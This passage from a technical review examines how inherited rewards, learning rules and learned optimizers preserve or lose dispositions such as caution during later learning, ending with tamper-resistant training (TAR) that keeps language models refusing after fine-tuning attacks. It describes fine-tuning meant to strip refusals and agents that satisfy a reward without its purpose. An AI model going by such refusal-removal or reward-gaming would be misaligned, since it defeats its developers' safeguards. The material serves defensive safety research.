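Not every inherited reward has a lasting effect. Engineers often speed up learning with *shaping rewards*, which give the agent credit for moving towards better states. A standard form assigns a potential $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the learner's discount factor. Let $\Phi$ be −10 inside a hazard zone and 0 outside, with $\gamma=0.99$. On entering the zone, the robot receives −9.9. If it leaves at the next step, it receives +10, which the discount reduces to 9.9 as seen from the moment of entry. The crossing costs nothing in total. Once the robot has learned to look far enough ahead, the shaping reward no longer gives it any reason to avoid the zone.

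Niekum notes that such rewards can be "learned away" and are equivalent to a choice of initial values for the learner. They therefore belong with the starting weights as carriers of inherited dispositions, even though they look like rewards. The agent cannot earn back an ordinary penalty for each step inside the zone, so that penalty continues to make the zone less attractive. An engineer who wants an inherited penalty to last should therefore check whether the agent can earn it back.

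### Inherited evaluations behind an inborn skill

David Ackley and Michael Littman built the classic simulation of inherited evaluations in 1991. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to evade and trees to hide in. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the simulation because the original paper did not include the code or most of the settings. Each agent has two simple networks that receive the same information about its surroundings, health and energy. The *action network* chooses movements, and it starts with inherited weights that change through learning. The *evaluation network* is also inherited, but it stays fixed for life and outputs a single number for how good the current situation is. Learning makes the last action more likely if that number rose from one step to the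 next, and less likely if it fell.

This reward is the difference between successive evaluations, like a shaping reward with no discount. But the cancellation doesn't apply here, because the learning algorithm responds only to the latest change and never adds up future rewards.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each version, for up to 2,000 steps. Populations that both evolved and learned survived for 1,075 steps on average. Those that learned without inheriting anything survived for 1,015, those that evolved without learning for 837, and agents with fixed random networks for 905. Inheritance thus helped learners survive about 60 steps longer, a modest gain that could have come from either network. The trials may also have been too short for evolution.

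The original experiment is more informative about how an evaluation can decay. Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues, in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, quote Ackley and Littman's explanation that a well-adapted action network "apparently shielded the maladapted learning network from the fitness function". Agents were born able to evade carnivores and didn't need to learn how, so mutations that spoiled their inherited evaluation of carnivores did little to reduce their fitness. In the previous section's formula, $s=qc$, the inborn skill had brought $c$ close to zero.

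The agents' inborn skill at evading carnivores probably kept the spoiled evaluation from training them to stop, because an agent that stays away from carnivores has few experiences near them that could be scored wrongly. This protection is fragile, because if the agent later loses some of its inborn skill through learning or a change in its surroundings, it will meet carnivores more often, and learning from the spoiled evaluation may then train it to stop evading them. A test that counts only violations would miss the problem. To find it, the tester would have to give the inherited evaluation to a learner with random starting weights and observe what it learns to do.

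Damoulas and colleagues also compared inherited rewards with inherited preferences for particular actions. Their agents had to keep one or two internal levels, such as energy, near a target by choosing actions that raised or lowered them. When the researchers reversed the effect of every action in each generation, agents that inherited a reward for changes in these levels and learned their actions anew could still reach the maximum score repeatedly, while agents that inherited the value of each action could not. The scores of this second group dropped suddenly at each reversal even when reversals came only every 600 generations.

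That is good evidence that a reward can survive a change that makes inherited actions useless. It shows nothing about safety while the agent relearns, because the researchers scored each agent only after at least 10,000 learning cycles and did not count mistakes made during those cycles.

### Rewards learned by gradient

Exhaustive search works only when the candidate rewards are few and simple. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, instead used gradients to train a reward network. This recurrent network computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's whole lifetime so far, including past task rewards. The agent starts each lifetime with a random policy and learns only from the intrinsic reward. The outer loop scores the agent by the task reward it collects over the lifetime.

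Let $\eta$ be the parameters of the reward network and $\theta$ those of the policy $\pi_\theta$. The outer loop adjusts $\eta$ along

$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,G^{\text{life}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\nabla_\eta\theta\,\big].$$

The last factor measures how a change in the reward network would have altered the policy that the agent learned. The middle factor measures how a change in the policy would have altered the probability of the action $a$ that the agent took in state $s$. $G^{\text{life}}$ is the task reward that the agent collects in the rest of its lifetime. If this reward is high, the outer loop shifts the reward network so that the agent learns to take that action more often.

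A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to backpropagate through, so Zheng and colleagues cut the gradient off after a small number of them. A second network estimates the remaining task reward, which lets the outer loop credit a learned reward for benefits that arrive after the cut-off. This partly avoids the short-horizon bias described earlier. Using the score from a single episode instead of the whole lifetime gave worse results in three of the four test worlds.

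One of the worlds comes close to a test of an inherited aversion. It contains three objects whose values are redrawn for each lifetime: A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The trained reward network discouraged visits to B throughout training, encouraged the agent to try A and C, and then favoured whichever was better. New agents thus acquired an aversion to B, which had never been beneficial in earlier lifetimes.

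They also learned to try A, even though it could be the most harmful of the three. Visiting A instead of C reduces reward by 0.25 on average, but knowing A's value adds about 0.15 in every later episode, so the agent recovers the loss within two further episodes. The outer loop counted harm only as lost reward. If A sometimes destroyed the agent, the same method would discourage trying it only if the lifetime score included the full loss.

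In another world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The reward network learned to penalise the currently best behaviour a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent's choices more random and helped it adapt. In an unchanging world, penalties on the same schedule might weaken a commitment that the agent should have kept. Zheng and colleagues didn't test that case.

The researchers did test whether the rewards transfer to different learners. With the three objects, they swapped the commands for left and right and for up and down, or added four diagonal moves. Separately, they replaced the learning algorithm with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The inherited reward remained useful in all these cases because it depends on what happens to the agent, not on which command produced it. Policies prepared by MAML and RL² did badly when the directions were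 reversed, and the researchers could not apply them to the extra moves or the new algorithm.

With the original controls, however, RL² did better than the inherited reward. Agents with inherited policies performed well from the start, while those with an inherited reward first had to learn how to move. The inherited-reward agents eventually overtook MAML and roughly matched RL². This suggests that a safety prior can combine the two, with an inherited policy guiding the agent's early behaviour and an inherited reward helping it relearn that behaviour after its body changes. The transfer tests changed the agent's controls and learning method but not what was harmful, so they don't show how well an inherited aversion works against new kinds of danger.

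### Whose gains the outer loop counts

In the experiments described so far, each agent's reward served its own fitness. Safety often concerns harm to others, and an outer loop that scores individuals may not favor a reward that discourages such harm. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) examined this problem in two five-player games in which each player earns a point for every apple they collect.

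In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a water supply, which earns the cleaner nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so picking them too quickly destroys the crop. Players can also fine one another; the player who imposes a fine loses one point and the target loses 50.

Each agent learns from its own points plus an intrinsic reward

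$$u=\mathbf{v}^{\top}\sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}).$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}$ holds a running total of each of the five players' points, in which a point loses half its weight after about 27 steps. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has only two hidden units, and evolution sets its weights $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. Evolution could in principle produce a *prosocial* reward, which makes other players' gains rewarding, or a reward that does the opposite.

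Without a reward network, the five players together scored 0 in Cleanup, because nobody cleaned, and 400 in Harvest, the score they get by picking as fast as they can. When each agent had its own reward network, selected for that agent's points, and played with random partners, scores were no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.

The failure occurs because cleaning lowers the cleaner's own score. Suppose a player misses out on 10 apples while cleaning, and the cleaning grows 25 more, which the five players share equally. The group gains 15 apples, but the cleaner's share is only 5, which leaves the cleaner 5 short. Selection therefore removes reward networks that make their owners clean.

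Wang and colleagues found two arrangements that prevented this. In the first, each agent had its own reward network, but the program grouped agents that had recently been about equally cooperative. A cleaner then played with other cleaners and benefited from their work. Scores were very high, but the same grouping without reward networks did no better than the baseline. In the second, all five players in an episode used the same reward network, and the outer loop selected these networks by the group's total points. Partners were assigned at random, yet the scores matched those of the first arrangement and of an earlier method with a hand-designed aversion to inequality.

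The result shows that the outer loop's score and the choice of partners can determine whether a prosocial reward evolves. It doesn't isolate the effect of group selection, because the successful shared networks differed from the individual ones both in giving all players the same reward and in being scored on everyone's points.

The experiment is weaker evidence that a reward alone can carry such a disposition. The outer loop also copied the trained policies of successful agents, so cooperation could pass directly from one policy to the next. The reward networks kept evolving alongside the policies. To test the reward alone, the researchers would have had to freeze a final reward network, give it to agents with random policies, and see whether they learned to cooperate and kept cooperating.

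The evolved rewards also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' gains rewarding. The Harvest networks were more complex and had two large output weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents there also had to keep others from picking too much. A reward for everybody's recent apples could encourage the overpicking that ruins the crop in Harvest, but the researchers did not test this by moving a reward network from one game to the other.

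### How learning gets around a fixed reward

None of these studies reports both training learners far beyond the lifetimes that the outer loop scored and counting the harm they did. The box experiment supports persistence over thousands of steps, but it tested a useful habit, not a safety constraint. It is clearer how a learner could become unsafe while its inherited reward stays intact, because most of the ways this could happen follow from how the reward is used in learning.

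A task reward can outweigh an inherited reward when the two are added together, as the standing-penalty calculation showed. This could happen to Wang and colleagues' agents, which add the points from their own apples to the intrinsic reward. Raising the value of every apple would make little difference, because the reward network takes the players' points as input and its output would rise too. But if a new task gave one player ten times as many points per apple and the others the same as before, that player's points from picking could outweigh its reward for the others' gains. The agents of Singh and Zheng learned only from the inherited reward, so no task reward could outweigh it, but they could pursue a new task only as far as the inherited reward happened to favour it.

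A learner can also satisfy its reward without achieving what the outer loop selected that reward for. Some of the rewards that Singh and colleagues tried in the box world led agents to keep both boxes open even more often than the best reward did, but those agents didn't take the time to eat. The search discarded those rewards because the agents had lower fitness scores, but it couldn't have discarded a reward that failed only in environments it never simulated. For example, a robot penalised for low range-finder readings might avoid all collisions in training but later, if it gained the ability to tilt its sensors, learn to point them away from obstacles.

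A reward with fixed parameters may still change in effect if it depends on something the agents learn. Wang and colleagues tried a version that used each player's learned estimate of its future points instead of its recent points. It was less stable and generally did worse, probably because the estimates had to become accurate before the reward was of any use. Their main version avoided this problem but assumed every agent knew exactly what the others had earned. In a real system, an agent that misreported its earnings could distort what the others learned.

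Finally, the reward may be wrong in a case that outer-loop training never included, as in the corridor with the welding station. One possible remedy is to let the reward evolve further. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) combines reinforcement learning with a simplified evolutionary process in a simulated world where the behaviour needed for survival may change and agents can't replay their past choices. Selection can correct an outdated reward there only if agents with it survive or reproduce less well than others. The correction would therefore come after some of the harm, and it might never come if the agents harmed others without reducing their own fitness.

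## Experiments with evolved plasticity and learned optimizers

A learner can inherit its learning rule as well as its reward. The reward determines which outcomes it comes to repeat, and the rule determines how its connections change in response. An inherited rule acts on every update, so its influence does not fade the way a starting weight's does. An outer loop might therefore find a rule that lets a robot learn new goals without disturbing its caution. Researchers have evolved and trained many learning rules, but they aimed to make learners faster or less forgetful, and they measured learning performance. None of them installed a safety prior and measured how much of it a rule preserved.

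### Evolving a Hebbian rule

A widely used general form of the Hebbian rule is

$$\Delta w=\eta\,(A\,xy+B\,x+C\,y+D).$$

$w$ is the strength of a connection, $x$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $y$ is the activity of the receiving neuron, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. $A$ sets how much the connection changes in response to joint activity, $B$ in response to the sender's activity, and $C$ in response to the receiver's. $D$ changes the connection at a constant rate regardless of activity. *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (2020) uses this rule and keeps all the coefficients fixed during an episode, so only the connection strengths change.

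For example, a connection might run from a range-finder neuron, whose activity is 1 near an obstacle and 0 elsewhere, to a neuron that applies the brake. With $\eta=0.1$, $A=1$, $B=C=0$ and $D=-0.01$, each step on which the robot brakes fully near an obstacle strengthens the connection by $0.1\times(1-0.01)=0.099$, and each step away from obstacles weakens it by 0.001. The gain from one braking step is therefore gone after 99 steps away from obstacles. If the robot stays away long enough, the weight falls below zero, and an obstacle then inhibits the brake. The rule stays the same, but the robot's caution depends on how recently it met an obstacle. With $D=0$, the connection would keep its strength however long the robot stayed away from obstacles, but it could never weaken, even if braking turned out to be the wrong response.

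The outer loop has to find coefficients that work. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, gave every connection its own five coefficients and collected them in one long vector $\mathbf{h}$. In each generation, their program makes $n$ copies of $\mathbf{h}$, adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to each and runs a whole lifetime with it. It then updates

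$$\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}+\frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(\mathbf{h}+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $F$ is the fitness of the lifetime and $\alpha$ is the step size. Noise that led to high fitness pulls $\mathbf{h}$ in its own direction. A network that drove a simulated racing car had 91,328 plastic connections, so evolution had to set 456,640 coefficients.

Each agent began its lifetime with random weights and received no reward during it. The best evolved rule still averaged 872 over 100 races, while the best network with evolved fixed weights scored 711. For a four-legged robot, the rule evolved on an intact body and on one with a damaged right front leg. The robot also learned to walk with a damaged left front leg, which it failed to do with fixed weights. The networks could recover after the researchers set a large part of their weights to zero.

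That recovery makes plasticity rules an interesting place to store a safety prior. A good rule can restore the behaviour from almost any weights, whereas a disposition stored in the starting weights is lost once they are overwritten. But the robot's lifetime was only 1,000 steps, the same length used to score it during evolution, and its fitness was the distance it walked. The rule also didn't use task reward, so reward could not pull the robot away from the evolved behaviour, and an engineer could not have used it to teach the robot a new goal.

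Evolution can also set how much of a network learns. *Stable Lifelong Learning* (2021), which proposes spiking neurons as a remedy for instability in plastic networks, notes that evolving the starting weights together with the coefficients can produce either mostly static or highly plastic networks. A connection with $\eta=0$ never changes during a lifetime, so it works like part of a reflex. Evolution could preserve caution by fixing individual connections this way, but only if losing that caution would lower the score within the simulated lifetime.

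### Learning new things without losing old ones

Ordinary neural networks tend to lose earlier skills quickly when they train on new ones (*catastrophic forgetting*). A modular network avoids this by reserving different parts for different tasks and freezing each part once a task has used it. In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) object that such hand-designed schemes scale poorly and that the frozen parts can't improve with later experience. The second objection is more serious for a safety prior, because the network couldn't correct a frozen mistake about what is dangerous.

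An outer loop can instead look for a division of labour that reduces forgetting. Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, split a network into two parts. The first turns an image into a set of features, and only the outer loop changes it. The second turns the features into an answer and learns during the lifetime, one example at a time. Their objective, called OML, is

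$$\min_{\theta,W}\;\sum_{T}L_T\big(\theta,\;U_k(W;\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ are the weights of the fixed part, $W$ are the starting weights of the learning part, and $U_k$ returns those weights after $k$ updates. The loss $L_T$ covers everything in problem $T$ and not just the latest examples, so the outer loop pays for whatever the learner forgets.

In the one-weight model, a disposition survived learning that pulled in other directions. OML trains the features so that different lessons pull in different directions, or in the same direction where they agree. Javed and White also tried training only the starting weights, as MAML does, but this didn't prevent forgetting. This is some evidence, though from a different kind of task, that starting weights alone are not a reliable way to preserve what a learner must not lose.

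Their main test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The learner saw 200 characters in succession, with five images of each, so it made 1,000 updates. Calculating gradients through all 1,000 updates took too much computation, so the outer loop went through the sequence five steps at a time.

Beaulieu and colleagues extended this to 600 characters with ANML, a method inspired by *neuromodulation*, in which chemical signals in the brain change how neurons respond and learn. A second network, the gating network, takes each image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every feature in the main network. The main network multiplies each feature by its number before using it. A feature multiplied by zero has no effect on the answer, and the weights applied to it receive no update. The gating network, which stays fixed during the lifetime, therefore controls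 which parts of the main network act and which parts learn.

In the test, the learner saw 15 images of each character once and in order, for a total of 9,000 updates. Only its last layer could change. The researchers then showed it five new images of every character. They also trained copies on the same images in mixed order, which prevents forgetting, and calculated how much accuracy the learner lost by seeing the images in sequence.

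| Method | Accuracy after 600 characters | Accuracy lost to sequential order |
|---|---:|---:|
| ANML | 63.8% | 10% |
| OML, last layer learns | 44.2% | 27% |
| OML, last two layers learn | 18.2% | 70% |

Networks without meta-learning lost 99%. ANML's retention is more impressive because its outer loop simulated only 20 inner steps, 1/450 of the test's length. After each 20 steps on one character, the outer loop tested the learner on that character and on 64 images drawn at random from all the training characters, so it directly penalised even small losses of old knowledge. A designer could add hazards to the random set, or to its equivalent for a robot, so that the outer loop penalises any update that weakens caution, even when the new task is unrelated to safety.

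The retention figures don't carry over to safety. The learner remembered characters it had learned during its lifetime, whereas a safety prior is in place before the lifetime begins. More importantly, learning the 600th character never rewarded the learner for getting the first one wrong, but a robot that finds a rewarding shortcut through a hazard zone has a direct incentive to give up its caution. The difference between the two OML versions also shows that some of the retention came from limiting what could change. Finally, the researchers chose a separate learning rate for each sequence length, while a robot's designers would have to choose one without knowing how many tasks lie ahead.

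Gating could also create a new way to generalize wrongly. If the gating network classifies a familiar hazard in unfamiliar surroundings as a different kind of input, it may switch off the features that make the robot cautious, even though no weights have changed. Newer systems such as the assembly robots of Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly divide their weights into fixed and changing ones, but their tests did not address this either. Coursey and colleagues (2026) did count violations, and their simulated ant forgot almost nothing but constantly broke its speed limit.

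### How a learned optimizer works

Hebbian rules respond to activity. Most artificial networks learn from gradients, which a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam turns into changes to the weights. A learned optimizer replaces that formula with a small network. The basic design in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* works like this:

1. The network in training processes some data, and the program calculates the gradient of the loss for each weight.
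2. For every weight, the program assembles a list of features, including the current gradient, a running average of past gradients and a measure of their usual size.
3. The small network, which is the same for all weights, turns these features into a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$.
4. The program subtracts $\lambda_1 d\,e^{\lambda_2 m}$ from the weight, usually with $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.001$.

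For example, if $d=2$ and $m=500$, the weight falls by about 0.0033. The outer loop repeats this over whole training runs and adjusts the small network to lower the losses throughout those runs.

A learned optimizer's inputs limit what it can protect. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the inputs of OPEN, an optimizer designed for reinforcement learning: the weight's current value, its gradient, six running averages, two measures of training progress, the inactivity of the neuron the weight feeds, and the depth of its layer. None of these indicates whether the weight contributes to safe behaviour. The inputs also exclude the weight's inherited value, so an optimizer without its own memory could not keep weights tied to their starting values, which is what made dispositions last in the mathematical model. It could learn to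 change some layers slowly, but that would preserve bad habits along with good ones.

### Runs longer than the training horizon

VeLO, from 2022, was the most ambitious learned optimizer. Training it took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO beat Adam on a wide variety of tasks but failed to generalize to models with more than 600 million parameters. On Atari games, agents trained with VeLO stopped improving early.

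Their own optimizer, Celo2, took 4.5 GPU-hours to train. Its outer loop used four tasks in which a tiny network classifies images of 8 by 8 pixels, with training runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. They then used Celo2 to train an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest run in its own training. Celo2 remained stable and did better than VeLO and AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimizer. It reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, although VeLO's training had included ImageNet and runs of 200,000 steps. Celo2 also remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

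This is strong evidence that a learned rule can work far beyond its training horizon, but Celo2 learns only part of the rule. Moudgil and colleagues had an engineer, rather than the outer loop, tune the step size for each task and lower it on a fixed schedule. An earlier version that learned its own schedule had failed on large tasks. Short-horizon bias distorts the step size most, so Celo2 may generalize to long runs partly because its outer loop no longer controls it. Anyone who wants a learned rule that preserves safety would also have to choose between learning the step size and setting it by hand, since step size determines how fast an inherited disposition decays.

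The later steps of a run are hard for a learned optimizer for two reasons. Small errors in each update accumulate, so the state at step 2,000 reflects all the previous errors. The usual restarts from scratch also keep returning the optimizer to early steps that it already handles well. A run that goes wrong late can also produce huge outer gradients, which disturb the outer loop for some time afterwards.

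*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning* proposes a method, ELO, that restarts training from late states. After each run, the program saves the complete state at the step with the lowest loss, after which the loss either rose or stopped improving. The next run has an 80% chance of starting from that saved state and otherwise starts from fresh weights. On average, four continuations follow each fresh start, so the optimizer learns from the part of training where it tends to fail.

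These restarts made the outer loop unstable when used alone, because a half-trained optimizer ruined the difficult states it was given. ELO therefore starts with a hand-designed expert making all the updates while the learned optimizer imitates their direction and size, and then gradually passes control to the learned optimizer. When each component was tested separately, imitation accounted for much of the improvement. Adding the restarts helped further, and their advantage grew towards the end of training.

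Like Celo2, the ELO optimizers were trained on only four small image tasks, two with handwritten or printed digits (MNIST and SVHN), one with clothing and one with everyday objects and animals. On ImageNet, ELO raised the accuracy achieved with a simple learned optimizer from 32.1% to 75.2% for one type of network, and with Celo2 from 75.9% to 76.4%. In language modelling, the ELO version of Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, on models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did best at 1.3 billion. The researchers acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

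The restarts could be useful for safety if ELO chose which states to save by safety violations rather than by task loss, as it does now. A robot's caution may decline while its task loss keeps falling, and ELO would then save a state in which much of that caution was already lost. A safety version would test each learner for violations during training and restart from the last state before violations began to rise.

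### Discovered rules for reinforcement learning

A learned optimizer still starts from a loss that people wrote, but some outer loops learn the loss as well. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues trained a complete update rule in toy environments and found that it could also train agents to play Atari games reasonably well.

DiscoRL, its successor at Google DeepMind, matched the best hand-designed methods. Each agent outputs its choice of action and a set of predictions with no meaning fixed in advance (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). A *meta-network* takes the agent's predictions and rewards as input and defines the loss that the agent is trained to reduce. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns from the same meta-network, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network to improve the agents' performance.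 The predictions acquire meaning during this process, and some came to indicate that large rewards were coming.

The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, on a wider collection of environments. Both performed well in games they had not trained on, and with larger agents and more data than the outer loop had used. Like Celo2, they transferred much further than their training conditions would suggest. However, these results are game scores, so they don't show whether a safety disposition would last.

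Learners that share a rule can also differ widely, even when their average performance is good. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) applied DiscoRL's procedure to 16 games generated by random neural networks. The resulting rule improved on its untrained version in all 26 games tested, though DQN, an older hand-designed algorithm, beat it on most of them. On Space Invaders, three agents trained with the rule scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average of 297. Two others, with the same rule and a different random start, scored 19 and 34, below the average of 150 for agents trained with the untrained rule. A safety claim about a rule therefore has to cover the learners that turn out badly, as well as the typical ones.

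The outer loop's score may not reward lasting behaviour. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had language models write and recombine update rules as program code. They scored each rule by the highest return that an agent reached at any time during training. Under that score, a rule whose agents reach 100 and then forget everything beats one whose agents reach 99 and stay there. This is reasonable if you keep the best copy of the agent and stop training, but it would be a poor choice for a learner that never stops.

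### Partners that also learn

DiscoRL's outer loop trained each agent alone, in an environment that did not adapt to it. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 with partners that were also learning and compared it with MAPPO, a standard hand-designed algorithm for teams of agents.

One test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and deliver soup. After 262,160 training steps, the researchers paired each agent with ten unfamiliar partners. They counted a collision at each step where the two cooks blocked each other or attempted conflicting moves.

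| | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score with its training partner | 2.81 | 18.49 |
| Score with unfamiliar partners, before training | 13.34 | 12.80 |
| Score with unfamiliar partners, after training | 9.96 | 2.99 |
| Collisions with unfamiliar partners, before training | 10.15% | 10.05% |
| Collisions with unfamiliar partners, after training | 12.77% | 28.13% |

Luo and Li attribute MAPPO's collisions to rigid conventions, such as fixed routes through the kitchen, which work only if the partner shares them, and credit the discovered rule with keeping its agents flexible. The first line of the table suggests instead that the Disco103 agents had changed less because they had learned far less. Both kinds of agent did worse with unfamiliar partners than they had before any training. With two partners that followed a competent fixed script, the team scored about 64 when the other cook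 was untrained, 47 when it was trained with Disco103 and 11 when it was trained with MAPPO. The team did best with the untrained cook because that cook left the partner to work.

Lack of learning may not be the whole explanation. Agents trained with OPEN learned even less than those trained with Disco103, scoring 0.10 with their training partners, yet their score with unfamiliar partners fell by 6.6 points, about twice as much as for Disco103 agents. To tell the possibilities apart, the researchers would have to compare Disco103 and MAPPO agents that were equally good at the game.

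Luo and Li note that Disco103 and MAPPO also use different internal predictions and store and reuse experience differently, so their results describe whole systems, not just learning rules. Their comparison of OPEN with ordinary MAPPO is easier to interpret because only the optimizer changes. Luo and Li call their main findings "laws", but each comes from a handful of simulated games. One is a straight line fitted to six settings of a single flocking task.

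The most useful result for safety testing comes from a navigation game, in which a pair of agents trained with Disco103 improved by 1.066 points over the first 131,080 steps. When Luo and Li then put a trained agent back with its original, untrained partner, the pair scored 0.119 points less than it had before training. The agent itself had become slightly worse, and the improvement came from its partner's learning and from habits that only this pair shared. With eight times as much training, Disco103's agents also improved with unfamiliar partners.

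A violation count could mislead in the same way. If a careful partner learns to stay out of a careless robot's path, collisions will fall while the robot's own caution decays, and the decay will show only when someone replaces the partner. A reflex can also mask an unsafe policy, but here the protection comes from another learner and nobody designed it.

A learning rule can also rely on assumptions about how an agent's partners learn. In the flocking task, Luo and Li let the partner learn from a separate copy of the world, so that it no longer adapted to the agent beside it. The average score during training fell from 0.31 to −0.44 with Disco103 but stayed at about 0.45 with MAPPO. A rule that works in many single-agent games can thus behave quite differently when other learners are present, even if the rule itself is unchanged.

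### Testing whether a rule preserves caution

An experiment on safety would copy one policy that reliably avoids hazards into every learner. The learners would have the same network, tasks and stored experience, and differ only in their update rule. One group would use a rule trained by an outer loop that counted violations after later learning, a second would use a rule trained by the same outer loop without that count, and a third would use Adam.

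Each learner would then go through a series of new tasks with no penalty for violations, so any remaining caution must be inherited. Some tasks would have nothing to do with hazards. Others would reward a shortcut through a hazard zone, creating a conflict that the Omniglot tests lacked. The series should be much longer than the outer loop's horizon, perhaps 25 times as long, as in the Celo2 test.

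At regular intervals, the researchers would copy each learner, freeze the copy and count its violations with any reflex or shield removed. They would also move the hazards and bring in unfamiliar partners. They would compare learners at equal task performance as well as after equal numbers of steps. Otherwise, a rule could look safe because its learners had barely learned, which may have happened with Disco103 in the kitchen.

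The starting policy should also contain a harmless habit, such as always circling obstacles to the left, that is about as hard to unlearn as its caution. A rule that preserves both equally well merely resists change, while one that preserves the caution longer protects something more specific. Another group of learners should get the same rule with random starting weights. If they also became cautious without a penalty, the rule itself would be producing the caution, as Najarro and Risi's rules produced the ability to walk. If they didn't, the rule could only protect caution stored elsewhere, such as in the starting weights.

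Reading the rule is unlikely to replace such a test. Goldie and colleagues tried to translate learned algorithms into short formulas that people can inspect, but this worked poorly for rules with many inputs or a memory.

The researchers would also have to repeat the outer loop, as with evolved starting weights, to test the method and not just one rule. ELO's outer loops took less than seven GPU-hours each, so repeating one for image classification takes little compute. Gaspard's single, small discovery run for reinforcement learning took about 616 GPU-hours, so ten such runs would take more than 6,000.

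## Language models trained to keep refusing after further fine-tuning

Researchers have tried something close to this experiment on language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the models often keep learning afterwards, because customers fine-tune them on their own data and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. Either kind of training can weaken the refusals, and some people fine-tune a model for that purpose.

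Several defences therefore simulate later fine-tuning during the original training. An outer loop runs the simulated fine-tuning, measures whether the resulting model still refuses, and adjusts the weights that the developer will release. The refusals correspond to a safety prior, the released weights to its carrier, and each fine-tuning run to a lifetime. The models have billions of weights, and the tests, unlike most of the experiments on rewards and learning rules, measure harmful behaviour directly. But most of these tests use fine-tuning meant to destroy the refusals, which puts more pressure on a disposition than ordinary learning usually does.

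### The objective

The clearest example is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed for models with public weights. Its outer loop solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{keep}}\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

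Here $\theta$ is the weights to be released, and $a$ is a simulated fine-tuning run that turns them into $a(\theta)$. The outer loop draws these runs from a collection $\mathcal{A}$. The loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low if the model is still safe after the run, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low if the released model is still useful before it. The two constants $\lambda$ set how much each loss counts.

Without the second term, the outer loop could satisfy the first by filling the network with noise, which would leave the model unable to write anything, harmful or not. TAR also reverses MAML's objective by searching for starting weights from which one kind of training fails.

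### One outer step of TAR

TAR begins with a model that already refuses. The program then repeats the following step, 100 times in the version for refusals.

1. It copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on harmful replies.
2. At regular points along this run, it measures on separate examples how strongly the copy prefers a refusal to a harmful reply. Each point counts as a complete attack of a different length, so a single run supplies many simulated attacks.
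3. For each point, it calculates how the copy's weights would have to change to strengthen that preference, and it averages the results.
4. It calculates a second gradient on ordinary text and instructions. This one keeps the model's predictions accurate and its internal activations close to what they were before TAR began.
5. It adds the two gradients, weighted by the constants in the objective, applies the sum to the original weights and discards the copy.

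Applying the copy's gradient to the original weights is an approximation. Calculating the exact gradient would mean tracking the effect of every starting weight through all 64 updates, which takes too much computation for a model of this size. TAR instead treats the whole run as a fixed shift, $a(\theta)=\theta+\delta$, even though $\delta$ depends on $\theta$. Under this approximation, any change in the starting weights produces an equal change in the final weights, whereas the actual influence of the starting weights fades as learning continues.

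The choice of safety loss also matters. A second version of TAR prevents a model from answering questions about dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model simply to maximize the attacker's loss, that loss rose sharply for the first few simulated steps but stayed low later in the run. This scored well on the outer loop's objective but protected the model only at the beginning of a lifetime. Training the model to make its predictions on dangerous topics as uncertain as possible eventually protected it for all 64 steps.

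### What TAR achieved in 2024

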